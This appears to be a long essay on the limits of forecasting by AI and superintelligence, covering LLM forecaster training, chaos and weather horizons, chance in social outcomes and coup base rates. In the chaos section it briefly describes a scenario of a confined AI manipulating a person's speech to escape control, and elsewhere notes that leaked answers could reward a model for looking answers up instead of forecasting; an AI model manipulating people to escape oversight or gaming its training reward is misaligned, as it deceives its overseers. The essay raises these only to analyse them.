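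Outcomes are a noisy training signal. Suppose the president of country X has a 70% chance of leaving office by July. If he leaves, a forecast of 95% scores better than a forecast of 70%, so training rewards overconfidence seven times out of ten. The 70% forecast scores better on average, but the model needs many similar questions to learn this. Lee and colleagues point out that similar events are often scarce. They add that a model can score well on a yes-or-no question with poor reasoning, which is much harder in mathematics.

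The method used to adjust the model can also introduce errors. A common method compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same question, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those scores. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can distort the probabilities a model learns to give when a question has more than two possible outcomes. This happens because the divisor depends on which outcome occurred, so some outcomes can count for too much. The paper's system forecasts the same event on several dates, which gets more training out of each outcome. The paper also separates the error caused by failing to find evidence from the error caused by giving the wrong probability for the evidence found.

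### Leaked answers

Training and testing on past events, known as backtesting, is useful only if the model has no access to the outcome. The outcome may be in its original training data, or a search may return an article from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. Websites often update old pages, so a harmless search for analysis of Google's share price could return a page that states the answer, even if the search tool is supposed to exclude later articles.

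Lee and colleagues say that leaks like these, along with small samples, undermined several 2024 claims that AI was close to matching superforecasters. A leak during training could do further harm by rewarding the model for finding answers instead of forecasting them.

Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained a leak. If a forecast drew on 50 results and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 56%. They used another language model to flag suspicious results, and removing everything it flagged only changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This is reassuring, but the model missed nine of the 25 real leaks that people found when they checked a sample of 502 results by hand. The live test is better evidence because nobody knew the answers. The system scored 0.100 on that test and the market scored 0.111, a difference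 too small to be conclusive with 64 questions.

*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training models on questions about events that haven't happened yet. The researchers store the models' forecasts and assign rewards once the outcomes are known. Three open-source models improved over successive days of training. But a question about the next six months takes six months to produce a reward.

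### What training has achieved so far

Training on outcomes has helped small models catch up with much larger ones. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B this way, improving its Brier score by 27% and halving its calibration error. It then outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. The smaller model had no new information about the world except what it gained in training, so much of the gain probably came from better use of the information it already had.

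In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search as well as forecast, using more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket. On 265 questions it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, where lower is better, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. A difference of 0.002 on so few questions is no evidence that the small model is better, but the small model ran at about 5% of the cost. Its lead was largest on questions where the market had been most uncertain, which also leave the most room for improvement.

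These experiments show that training can reduce the computation needed for good forecasts, but the researchers trained fairly small open models, so it remains unshown that training can make the strongest models much more accurate than aggregated human forecasts. Finding enough training questions may not be a serious obstacle, since *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a way to generate them in large numbers from the daily news. But the news covers far more elections and interest rate decisions than coups, so a model trained this way would have to learn about coups mostly from other kinds of events.

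## Chaos and the length of a possible forecast

Forecasters never know the starting state of a chaotic system exactly, and their errors grow over time. In the simplest case, an error δ at the start becomes δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the longest useful forecast horizon:

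T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Dividing the starting error by k adds (ln k)/λ to the horizon, however long the horizon already was. Halving the error adds (ln 2)/λ, which is the time an error takes to double.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that errors about the politics of country X double every month, and that a forecast stays useful until its error has grown 64-fold. The horizon is then six months. Better knowledge of the starting state would extend it like this:

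| Starting error | Horizon |
|---|---|
| As now | 6 months |
| 10 times smaller | 9.3 months |
| 1,000 times smaller | 16 months |
| 1,000,000 times smaller | 26 months |

Under the formula, each further month of forecast requires halving the starting error again, so each thousandfold improvement adds ten months. A superintelligence could still gain a lot, because ten months' extra warning of a coup would be very valuable.

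Better reasoning can increase T only by correcting a faulty model of the system or by estimating its starting state more precisely from the same evidence.

### Pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, applies this to an idealised game of pinball. Three disks form a triangle. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly, and the player tries to keep it between the disks for as long as possible.

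If two balls travel towards a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they strike its curved surface at angles that differ by at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius. The bounce doubles this difference, so after crossing the gap L to the next disk, the balls are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d. An error in a ball's position therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres wide. After 12 bounces, an error of that size grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it. If the starting error were a thousand atoms wide, this would happen after about eight bounces, so measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about four bounces.

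Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out a launch more precise than the width of an atom. For an object as heavy as a steel ball, the principle allows a much smaller error, and the atomic roughness of the ball and disks is a more likely obstacle. But this hardly affects his conclusion, because even an error ten million times smaller would extend the forecast by only ten bounces.

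### A ceiling that intelligence can't lift

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that even a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics, would be unable to predict some things. Instruments have finite precision, outside forces affect the system being forecast, and heat and quantum effects disturb every atom. Chaos amplifies these small uncertainties until the forecast is useless.

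This is their reply to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew all the forces and positions in nature. Even if exact knowledge of the present would make it possible to predict the future exactly, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present state isn't enough to predict its distant future even approximately.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses the argument against stories such as one in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in her next conversation, setting off a chain of events too complicated for any human to understand. To plan this, the AI would have to forecast how a tiny change spreads from person to person, which chaos would prevent.

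The argument is sound for any system known to be chaotic, but it doesn't establish how far the limit on prediction is above human ability. If the limit is 12 bounces, it's still possible to do much better than a player who can foresee only three. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that such limits exist but argues that they wouldn't stop a superintelligence from outsmarting people, which is a claim about action as well as prediction. To find the limit for a real system, we need to measure how forecast errors grow, and the best-studied example is the weather.

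### What longer weather forecasts have cost

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that weather forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade over roughly 40 years. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

Improving weather forecasts took a great deal of work and money. Forecasting centres bought supercomputers that now solve the equations of the atmosphere at about half a billion points for each time step. Satellite data made forecasts for the southern hemisphere almost as accurate as those for the northern. Researchers spent more than ten years developing one method of combining observations with earlier forecasts to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. They also improved how their models represent clouds and other processes too small to calculate directly.

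Heninger and Johnson suspect that progress has been steady because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder. The formula supports this. If errors double every three days, each extra day of forecast requires a starting error about 21% smaller than the last. The formula is only a rough guide here, because it leaves out better models, which account for some of the improvement.

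Missing information about one place can cause large forecast errors elsewhere. Bauer and colleagues describe a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014. They traced much of the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where wind measurements were sparse. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to its observed state, the error over Europe fell by about half. If politics works like this, a superintelligence might greatly improve a forecast by finding a single fact that other forecasters lacked.

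### Why the horizon may be finite

If λ is constant, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as they like by making the starting error small enough. This is true of the three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, but in 1969 he argued that it is not true of the atmosphere. Palmer explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that small features of the weather change faster than large ones. Errors in the position of a low-pressure system double about every three days, errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the cloud double faster still. As measurements improve, the remaining errors are in smaller features, so they grow faster.

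Palmer illustrates this with a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes brings in smaller features, whose errors double twice as fast, so the horizon grows by only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. However many times the forecaster halves the boxes, the total can't exceed 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 14 days. The table compares this with a system in which every halving adds the same 3.5 days:

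| Number of halvings | Horizon with equal gains | Horizon with shrinking gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 10.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 2 | 14 days | 12.3 days |
| 5 | 24.5 days | 13.8 days |
| 10 | 42 days | 14.0 days |

Lorenz wrote that in such a system the horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". If he was right, a superintelligence with a sensor in every cubic metre of air would still face a fixed limit. But nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property. The question is related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's unsolved Millennium Prize problems.

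The usual estimate of two weeks began as a rough one. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model lacked processes that matter for estimating the real limit. More recent estimates from physics-based models are slightly longer. One is 15 days for the middle latitudes, assuming starting errors ten times smaller than today's. In simulations that began from almost identical states, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

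### Machine-learned models and the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim think the limit may be much longer. They used GraphCast, an AI forecasting model trained on decades of past weather. *GraphCast (2022)*, which introduced the model, found that it significantly outperformed the most accurate operational systems of its type on 90% of 1,380 measures.

Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state at 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the actual weather. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and repeated the process many times. This cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts remained useful for 27.5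 days.

Vonich and Hakim chose these starting states already knowing the weather that followed, much as a historian could adjust her account of a country in January until it led to the coup in June. They showed that starting states exist from which GraphCast gets the next four weeks roughly right, but they have no way to find them in advance.

The changes may have compensated for flaws in GraphCast as well as correcting errors in the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim gave the changed starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error in its four-day forecasts fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

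In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the weather that followed. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced it by 87%. They can't tell how much of the reduction is real correction and how much is overfitting, in which the model fits the chance details of one outcome. They acknowledge that this makes their earlier case for a longer limit less certain.

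GraphCast also lacks the rapid growth of very small errors that Lorenz's argument depends on. Vonich and Hakim suggest that such errors may have little effect on large weather systems in reality. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, that the training data leave out small, fast features of the weather. They tested this on a simple artificial system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. When they trained an AI model on only the slow variables, its errors grew about one-eighth as fast as errors in the true system. It also forecast the slow variables much better than a model trained on all the variables.

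Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days, although its small errors grew more realistically. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, and each step can add an error.

A model in which small errors don't grow quickly can't show that fast-growing errors are harmless, so the two-week estimate still stands for now, though it is less certain. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues' results suggest that ignoring detail can improve a forecast. A political forecaster might do better following army pay and party splits than trying to track every quarrel in the barracks.

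The success of AI weather models is also a reason to doubt confident claims that something can't be forecast. By an earlier estimate, forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models now do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the past for a close match to today's weather, whereas AI models learn general patterns and can apply what they learn in one region to another.

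### What chaos leaves predictable

Nobody can say today whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when individual events aren't.

Weather forecasters use this fact by running a model about 50 times from slightly different starting states. If it rains in 35 of the runs, they can put the chance of rain at about 70%. Palmer notes that the spread of the runs also shows how predictable the weather is at that moment, since some starting states lead to much more uncertainty than others. When the runs differ as widely as the weather normally does at that time of year, the forecast gives no more information than climate records do.

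The base rate is the political equivalent of the climate. Beyond the point where a forecaster can tell which presidents are at greater risk, even a superintelligence could do no better than give every president the same chance of losing office. Its forecasts would be calibrated but have no resolution.

Different features of the same system also have different horizons. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale weather, one to two weeks for dangerous storms and heatwaves, about a month for large weather patterns, and about a season for unusual patterns in the global circulation. *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes (2026)* estimates a horizon of 20 to 40 days, depending on the model, for the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow tropical pattern.

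Some researchers now design AI models around this difference. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather, two weeks to two months ahead. It roughly matched the leading European physics-based system and beat it on several measures in weeks five and six.

Some parts of politics also change slowly. Tetlock's specialists were better at forecasting which states would have nuclear weapons in 25 years than which borders would change in five. This fits the idea that forecast horizons depend on the subject, though it doesn't show that borders are chaotic. Some political facts, such as the date of a scheduled election, may hardly be chaotic. Institutions can also shrink disturbances. If a president dies and her deputy keeps the same cabinet and policies, an error about her health may ruin a forecast of who will be president but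 have little effect on a forecast of which party will govern.

However, averages aren't always predictable. Heninger and Johnson warn that the statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably, and that other systems can settle into very different patterns depending on how they start. For example, small events in a new state's first months might determine whether it becomes a stable democracy or has a coup every few years. Its long-run rate of coups would then be as hard to forecast as those events.

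A good short-range model can also get the averages wrong. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year. Some runs became unstable, some drifted away from realistic weather, and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

### Why nobody has measured the growth rate for politics

Nobody knows even roughly how fast errors in political forecasts grow, although Daniel Reeves's comparison of most forecasting questions to next month's weather depends on knowing this. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives rates for some parts of the nervous system but none for any society. Errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds in one group of linked guinea pig neurons, and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in the human brain during an epileptic seizure. The paper also cites fairly clear evidence of chaos in traffic and more doubtful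 evidence in financial markets, and it leaves open whether a single person can change the course of history.

We can't use the rate at which errors grow in predicting neurons to work out the rate for governments, because fast chaos on a small scale may average out on a larger one. Even within one system, the rate depends on what we are trying to predict. *Deterministic Chaos in Tropical Atmospheric Dynamics* estimated that the details of local tropical weather were predictable for about two days and its general patterns for about 20. Politics would likewise have many rates, with one for cabinet quarrels and another for the balance of power between states.

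To measure any of them, researchers would first need a way to describe political situations in numbers and measure how far apart they are. Meteorologists can compare temperatures and pressures, but there is no agreed way to measure the difference between two countries that are identical except that in one of them a general has a grudge against the president.

Researchers would then need many pairs of nearly identical situations to see how quickly each pair diverged. The historical record doesn't contain these. Meteorologists can simulate them with models built on known physical laws, and can check their forecasts against the weather every day. Political scientists have no comparable laws, and coups are too rare to test forecasts that often.

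Finally, researchers would have to separate the growth of small errors from new shocks. A president's unexpected heart attack could ruin a forecast even if nothing in the country's politics were chaotic. AI Impacts notes that chaos and random noise are hard to tell apart in systems with many variables, even in financial markets, which produce huge amounts of data.

For the same reason, we can't estimate λ from the decline in forecasting accuracy as the horizon lengthens. That decline reflects new shocks and the forecasters' own mistakes as well as the growth of initial errors. A better experiment would give equally skilled AI forecasters evidence of different precision about the same events. If each tenfold improvement in precision extended their forecasts by the same number of weeks, the results would fit the formula, and that number of weeks would give an estimate of λ. The researchers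 would still need a way to measure the precision of political evidence, such as evidence about a general's loyalty.

Simulated societies are easier to study than real ones, because researchers can rerun them from almost the same starting point. But small errors may grow at a different rate in the simulation than in the real society. AI weather models, for example, can forecast well while getting the growth of small errors badly wrong.

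## How often chance decides political and social outcomes

Suppose someone could rerun the next six months in country X 100 times from exactly the same starting point. If the president lost office in 60 of the runs, nobody could improve on a 60% forecast by learning more about that starting point, and the irreducible error would be 0.24. If he lost office in all 100, a forecaster who had said 60% must have lacked information or misread it.

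Rerunning events from the same starting conditions can show, as a forecaster's record can't, whether an outcome was due to chance or forecasters just lacked information. But a rerun tests only whether the conditions the copies share determine the outcome. If two copies of a country have the same economy but different generals, and only one has a coup, someone who knew the generals might have predicted it. Nobody can rerun a country, but researchers have rerun a small music market, and some political accidents come close to a rerun.

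### Eight versions of one market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. In two experiments, 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

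Songs' shares of downloads differed between worlds. To measure by how much, the researchers compared each song's share in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences over all the songs. If a song had 10% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference would be 8 percentage points. The shares would have differed somewhat even without visible counts, because the worlds contained different people, so the researchers also compared random halves of the group that couldn't see the counts. The differences were larger between the worlds with visible counts than between these halves.

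In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors who could see the download counts got a list with the most downloaded song at the top. The worlds diverged more in the second experiment, and the gap between hits and failures was wider.

Quality still mattered, as measured by a song's popularity among people who chose without seeing the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. Within any one world, visitors seemed to agree about which songs were good, so someone who saw only that world might have thought its hits were bound to succeed. Historians explaining a revolution have the same problem because they see only one version of events.

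Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the visitors couldn't remove this unpredictability. This is true of the songs and of the visitors as a group. But different individuals arrived in each world, and a forecaster who knew each person's tastes and order of arrival might have worked out which songs would get an early lead. The experiment therefore shows irreducible error only for forecasters without that information. Even a superintelligence would rarely have comparable information about politics.

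A song can become popular because of an early lead it didn't earn. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the songs' true popularity ranking and showed visitors the false one. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

People deciding whether to join a protest or desert a ruling party also look at how many others have already done so. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets than on their website, and it may be stronger still when joining the losing side can mean prison. However, the website's visitors took part only once and couldn't discuss their choices, whereas ministers and generals can talk to one another and change their minds. The experiment shows that small early accidents can decide a collective outcome, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in politics.

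### How far a post will spread

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) ran a larger test using real behaviour on Twitter. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, they tried to forecast how many times people would share a post containing a link. They had 852 million such posts from February 2015, and trained their models on the first three weeks of the month to forecast the last week.

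They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. Forecasting the average every time scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 1. For yes-or-no events, R² is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the uncertainty, b(1 − b). The forecaster who picked out twenty presidents at higher risk had a Brier score of 0.0675, compared with 0.09 for the base rate, which gives an R² of 0.25.

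| What the model knew | R² |
|---|---|
| The content of the post and how often people had shared the same link before | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers | nearly 0.2 |
| Also how often people had shared the author's past posts | 0.42 |
| The same, for posts with complete data | 0.48 |

A model given only how often people had shared the author's past posts did almost as well as one given all the study's data. Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variation is chance. But diminishing returns from one kind of data don't show that other kinds wouldn't help. An earlier study with less data had reached only 0.34, and none of the new models were given, for example, what else was in the news that hour.

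The researchers therefore built an artificial network of 7 million users, in which they could rerun the same post many times. Whenever someone shared a post, each follower who hadn't yet shared it did so with a fixed probability. They started the same post from the same author 1,000 times and repeated this for many authors and levels of infectiousness, simulating 8 billion cascades in total.

If every post was equally infectious, a forecaster who knew the author and the infectiousness could reach an R² of at most 0.93. If infectiousness varied by only 15% from post to post, the limit fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew each post's exact value. Martin and colleagues think this is because more infectious posts produce cascades that are larger and much more variable. In one set of simulations, the limit also fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in the estimated infectiousness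 rose from 20% to 30%.

These limits apply to a forecaster who doesn't know which followers will share the post. The simulation picks who shares at random, so it assumes chance at the level of individuals and shows how much of that chance remains in the total. A superintelligence that could predict what each follower will do could beat 0.60.

*Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes* (Ormerod and Evans, 2011) simulates something closer to an uprising, in which people change sides under the influence of their neighbours in a network. Its regressions explained 32% to 46% of the variation in how many people eventually switched, depending on the shape of the network. In the standard version of this model, though, each person switches once a fixed share of neighbours has done so, and the same network with the same first movers always gives the same result.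 Someone who knew everybody's threshold could forecast that result perfectly, so the unexplained variation in that version comes entirely from missing information rather than chance.

A simple calculation shows how chance and ignorance can trade places as a movement grows. Suppose each protester in the capital of country X brings out r others on average, and the number varies at random from one protester to the next. (The calculation assumes a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events.) One initial protester then leads to 1/(1 − r) people on average, with a standard deviation of √(r/(1 − r)³):

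| Others brought out by each protester (r) | Average total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 |

When r is 0.9, chance makes it almost impossible to forecast how many people will join a protest that one person starts. But if 1,000 people start independently, the expected total is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 950, less than 10% of the total. The forecaster's main problem is then that she doesn't know r exactly. If r is 0.88, the expected total is about 8,300, and if it is 0.92, the expected total is 12,500. Better information about how people persuade one another would improve this forecast a lot, but it would hardly improve the forecast for a single protester.

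Martin and colleagues excluded forecasts made after a post had started to spread, which earlier work had found to be much more accurate. Political forecasters can wait for the first day's turnout and then update their forecasts. So where chance acts mainly at the start, it limits how early forecasts can be accurate, but a superintelligence that watched events closely could still give useful warning.

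### Forecasting how children's lives will turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could forecast individual lives from detailed records. It used data from a study of families in large US cities whose children were born around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Using this information, 160 teams submitted valid forecasts of six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the child's main carer had lost a job.

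The best forecast of grades had an R² of 0.19, so its typical error was only 10% smaller than that of forecasting the average grade for every child. Across the six outcomes, the best entries were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model. The size of the errors depended much more on which family the teams were forecasting than on the method they used.

Scores for different outcomes are hard to compare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that about 6% of the families in the training data experienced eviction, while 21% experienced a layoff. With those base rates, an R² of 0.05 would mean an improvement in the Brier score of 0.003 for eviction but 0.008 for layoffs. The same problem arises with coups, which are rarer than either.

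When so many teams fail to predict outcomes for the same families, they may all lack the same information, or nobody could have predicted those outcomes. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said in Princeton SPIA's *Research & Policy Briefs March 31, 2020* that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. She thought it was too early to tell which.

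Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They oversampled families whose children had done much better or much worse than the winning model had forecast. The paper separates irreducible error from learning error, the gap between the model's forecast and the true average for children with identical data.

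Some of what they found had happened too late for the teams to use. One girl's father died unexpectedly after the last survey available to them, her mother became depressed, and she later dropped out of school. A boy at an online school usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. During the term whose grades were being forecast, he worked in the basement and played video games. The model had forecast an average grade of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, and he got 1.75.

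In other cases, the information existed but the survey had not collected it. One girl got 3.75 against a forecast of 3.04, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble. Another had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. She got 1.25 against a forecast of 2.71.

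Lundberg and colleagues count all four cases as irreducible error, which is correct for anyone who has only the survey. But a superintelligence with more information could have reduced the error for the last two children, and perhaps for the first if the father had shown signs of illness. The interviews don't show how much of the total error came from each source. People also find it easy to explain an outcome they already know. The person who led each interview didn't know the child's grades beforehand, which reduces this problem, but the families did, and so did a colleague who asked follow-up questions at the end.

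Learning error is probably at least as serious in politics. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 features to 1,000 and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a linear model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 children. Adding features can make this worse by creating more combinations that the model has never seen. Political forecasters have fewer than 200 countries to learn from and at least as many things to measure. Lundberg and colleagues say that expert knowledge from outside the data could make up for having few cases, but they see no sign that such knowledge of people's lives exists. A superintelligence might acquire it, which would lower learning error without changing the role of chance.

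Later work did better with a different kind of data, essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, language models that analysed these essays predicted cognitive ability and educational outcomes about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. These outcomes may be easier to predict than a teenager's grades in one particular term, so the study doesn't show how much such essays would have helped the Challenge teams. It does suggest that a person's writing contains useful information that a standard survey may miss. The same could be true of political leaders' speeches and letters.

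### When an assassin misses

The Challenge did not show how much of the error was due to chance. Assassination attempts allow a sharper test, and they involve states. For *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2007) searched three American newspapers for attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They left out coups, as well as plots that never led to an attempt. Of the 298 attempts, 251 were serious, meaning that someone fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 killed the leader.

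Assassination attempts are more common in troubled times, so comparing countries that had one with countries that didn't would prove little. Jones and Olken instead compare serious attempts that succeeded with serious ones that failed. In both groups, an assassin got close enough to use a weapon, so the groups should differ mainly in where the bullet went or where the leader was standing. In 1976, for example, a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed several bystanders but not him.

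If luck decides whether an assassination attempt succeeds, successful and failed attempts should have occurred in similar countries. Jones and Olken checked eight characteristics in the year before the attempt, including whether the country was a democracy or at war and how long the leader had been in power. Only population differed significantly, and one such difference in eight comparisons isn't surprising.

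An autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year if an assassin killed its leader than if the attempt failed. Ten years after the attempt, these countries were 19 points more likely to be democracies if the assassin had succeeded, but the difference had largely faded after 20 years. Later changes of leader during those 20 years were also 19 points more likely to follow the country's rules if the assassin had succeeded. When the target led a democracy, whether the assassin succeeded made no detectable difference to the country's institutions.

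The results for war are weaker. A leader's death made escalation 33 percentage points more likely in conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year, and made larger wars 25 percentage points less likely to continue. Both estimates are only borderline significant, and the effect on larger wars isn't significant in data from after 1945. Jones and Olken found no effect on whether new wars began.

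"Luck" in this study means that the assassin's success had nothing to do with the country's politics, so a lucky result could still have been foreseeable. In 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded that would probably have killed him. He had left early to catch a train because bad weather prevented him from flying back to Berlin. A forecaster with a good weather report could have guessed that he would leave early, but to predict his escape she would also have needed to know about the bomb. The study shows that small accidents can change how a country is governed for years, but it leaves open how many of those accidents a better-informed forecaster could predict.

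An accident can have a large effect and still account for little of the total uncertainty. About 24% of serious attempts killed the leader. If this rate holds for autocrats, a forecaster who knew in advance whether the assassin would succeed could improve her expected Brier score for a democratic transition by 0.24 × 0.76 × 0.13², or about 0.003. Her score for whether the leader would survive would improve by 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.18. Knowing the outcome of the attempt would therefore improve her forecast of who rules next week about 60 times as much as her forecast of the country's type of regime next year.

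Serious assassination attempts are also rare. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader's annual chance of being assassinated has recently been below 0.3%, so assassination alone adds at most about 0.003 to the irreducible error of a one-year forecast of whether a leader will keep office. But leaders also have strokes, die in plane crashes and fall out with their allies, and the variance from independent accidents adds up. Nobody has made a full list of such events, so the study doesn't estimate how much chance affects politics overall.

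### The case that structure matters more than accidents

After Abraham Lincoln's death, the British politician Benjamin Disraeli claimed that assassination had "never changed the history of the world". On this view, large pressures such as poverty, education or rivalry between states make some outcomes likely whatever happens to any one person. Marxist historians have often argued something similar. The findings on autocrats count against Disraeli's claim, but a milder version of it is compatible with all of these studies.

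In the milder version, many different accidents can trigger the same event. Suppose the army of country X is so discontented that any of a dozen incidents could set off a mutiny, and there is a 20% chance of such an incident each month. The chance of a mutiny within a year is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. A forecaster who understands the discontent can confidently predict a mutiny within the year without knowing which incident will trigger it. But a forecast for a single month still has an irreducible error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, compared with 0.06 for the year.

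The First World War is the standard example. Jones and Olken remark that their finding on new wars, taken literally, suggests the war might have begun even if the assassin had missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Franz Ferdinand isn't in their data, because he was heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne rather than the country's leader. If killing a cautious leader starts a war and killing an aggressive one prevents a war, the average effect could also be zero even though the assassin's aim mattered both times. With only 59 deaths in the data, Jones and Olken could also have missed a moderate effect on the start of wars.

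The structural view has better support in democracies, where the rules usually provide a successor and limit what any leader can change. Jones and Olken's evidence suggests that the assassination of a democracy's leader shouldn't much change a forecast of whether the country will still be a democracy in ten years. If an assassin has shot at an autocrat, the forecast probability that the country will be a democracy in ten years should be about 19 percentage points higher if he dies than if he survives.

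## Forecasting coups, uprisings and the fall of leaders

Coups are so rare that even a good warning system would give mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has a 3% chance of a coup in any year, and a system gives a warning before 80% of coups but also in 10% of years without one. Over 1,000 country-years (a country-year is one country for one year), there would be 30 coups. The system would warn of 24 and give 97 false warnings in the other 970 country-years. Only 24 of the 121 warnings, or about 20%, would therefore be correct.

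Better systems would do as follows:

| Share of coups with a warning | Share of coup-free years with a warning | Chance of a coup after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% | 24% |
| 80% | 1% | 71% |
| 80% | 0.27% | 90% |
| 100% | 0.34% | 90% |

A warning multiplies the odds of a coup by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Raising the probability of a coup from 3% to 90% means multiplying the odds by 291, which is almost impossible unless false alarms are very rare, and catching every coup hardly helps. With 160 countries, false alarms would have to fall from about 16 a year to about two every five years.

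The real figures are similar to the 3% in this example. Researchers often use Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, which is an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the head of government. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Broader kinds of upheaval, including uprisings and civil wars, begin in about 2% of country-years.

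### What "80% accuracy" meant

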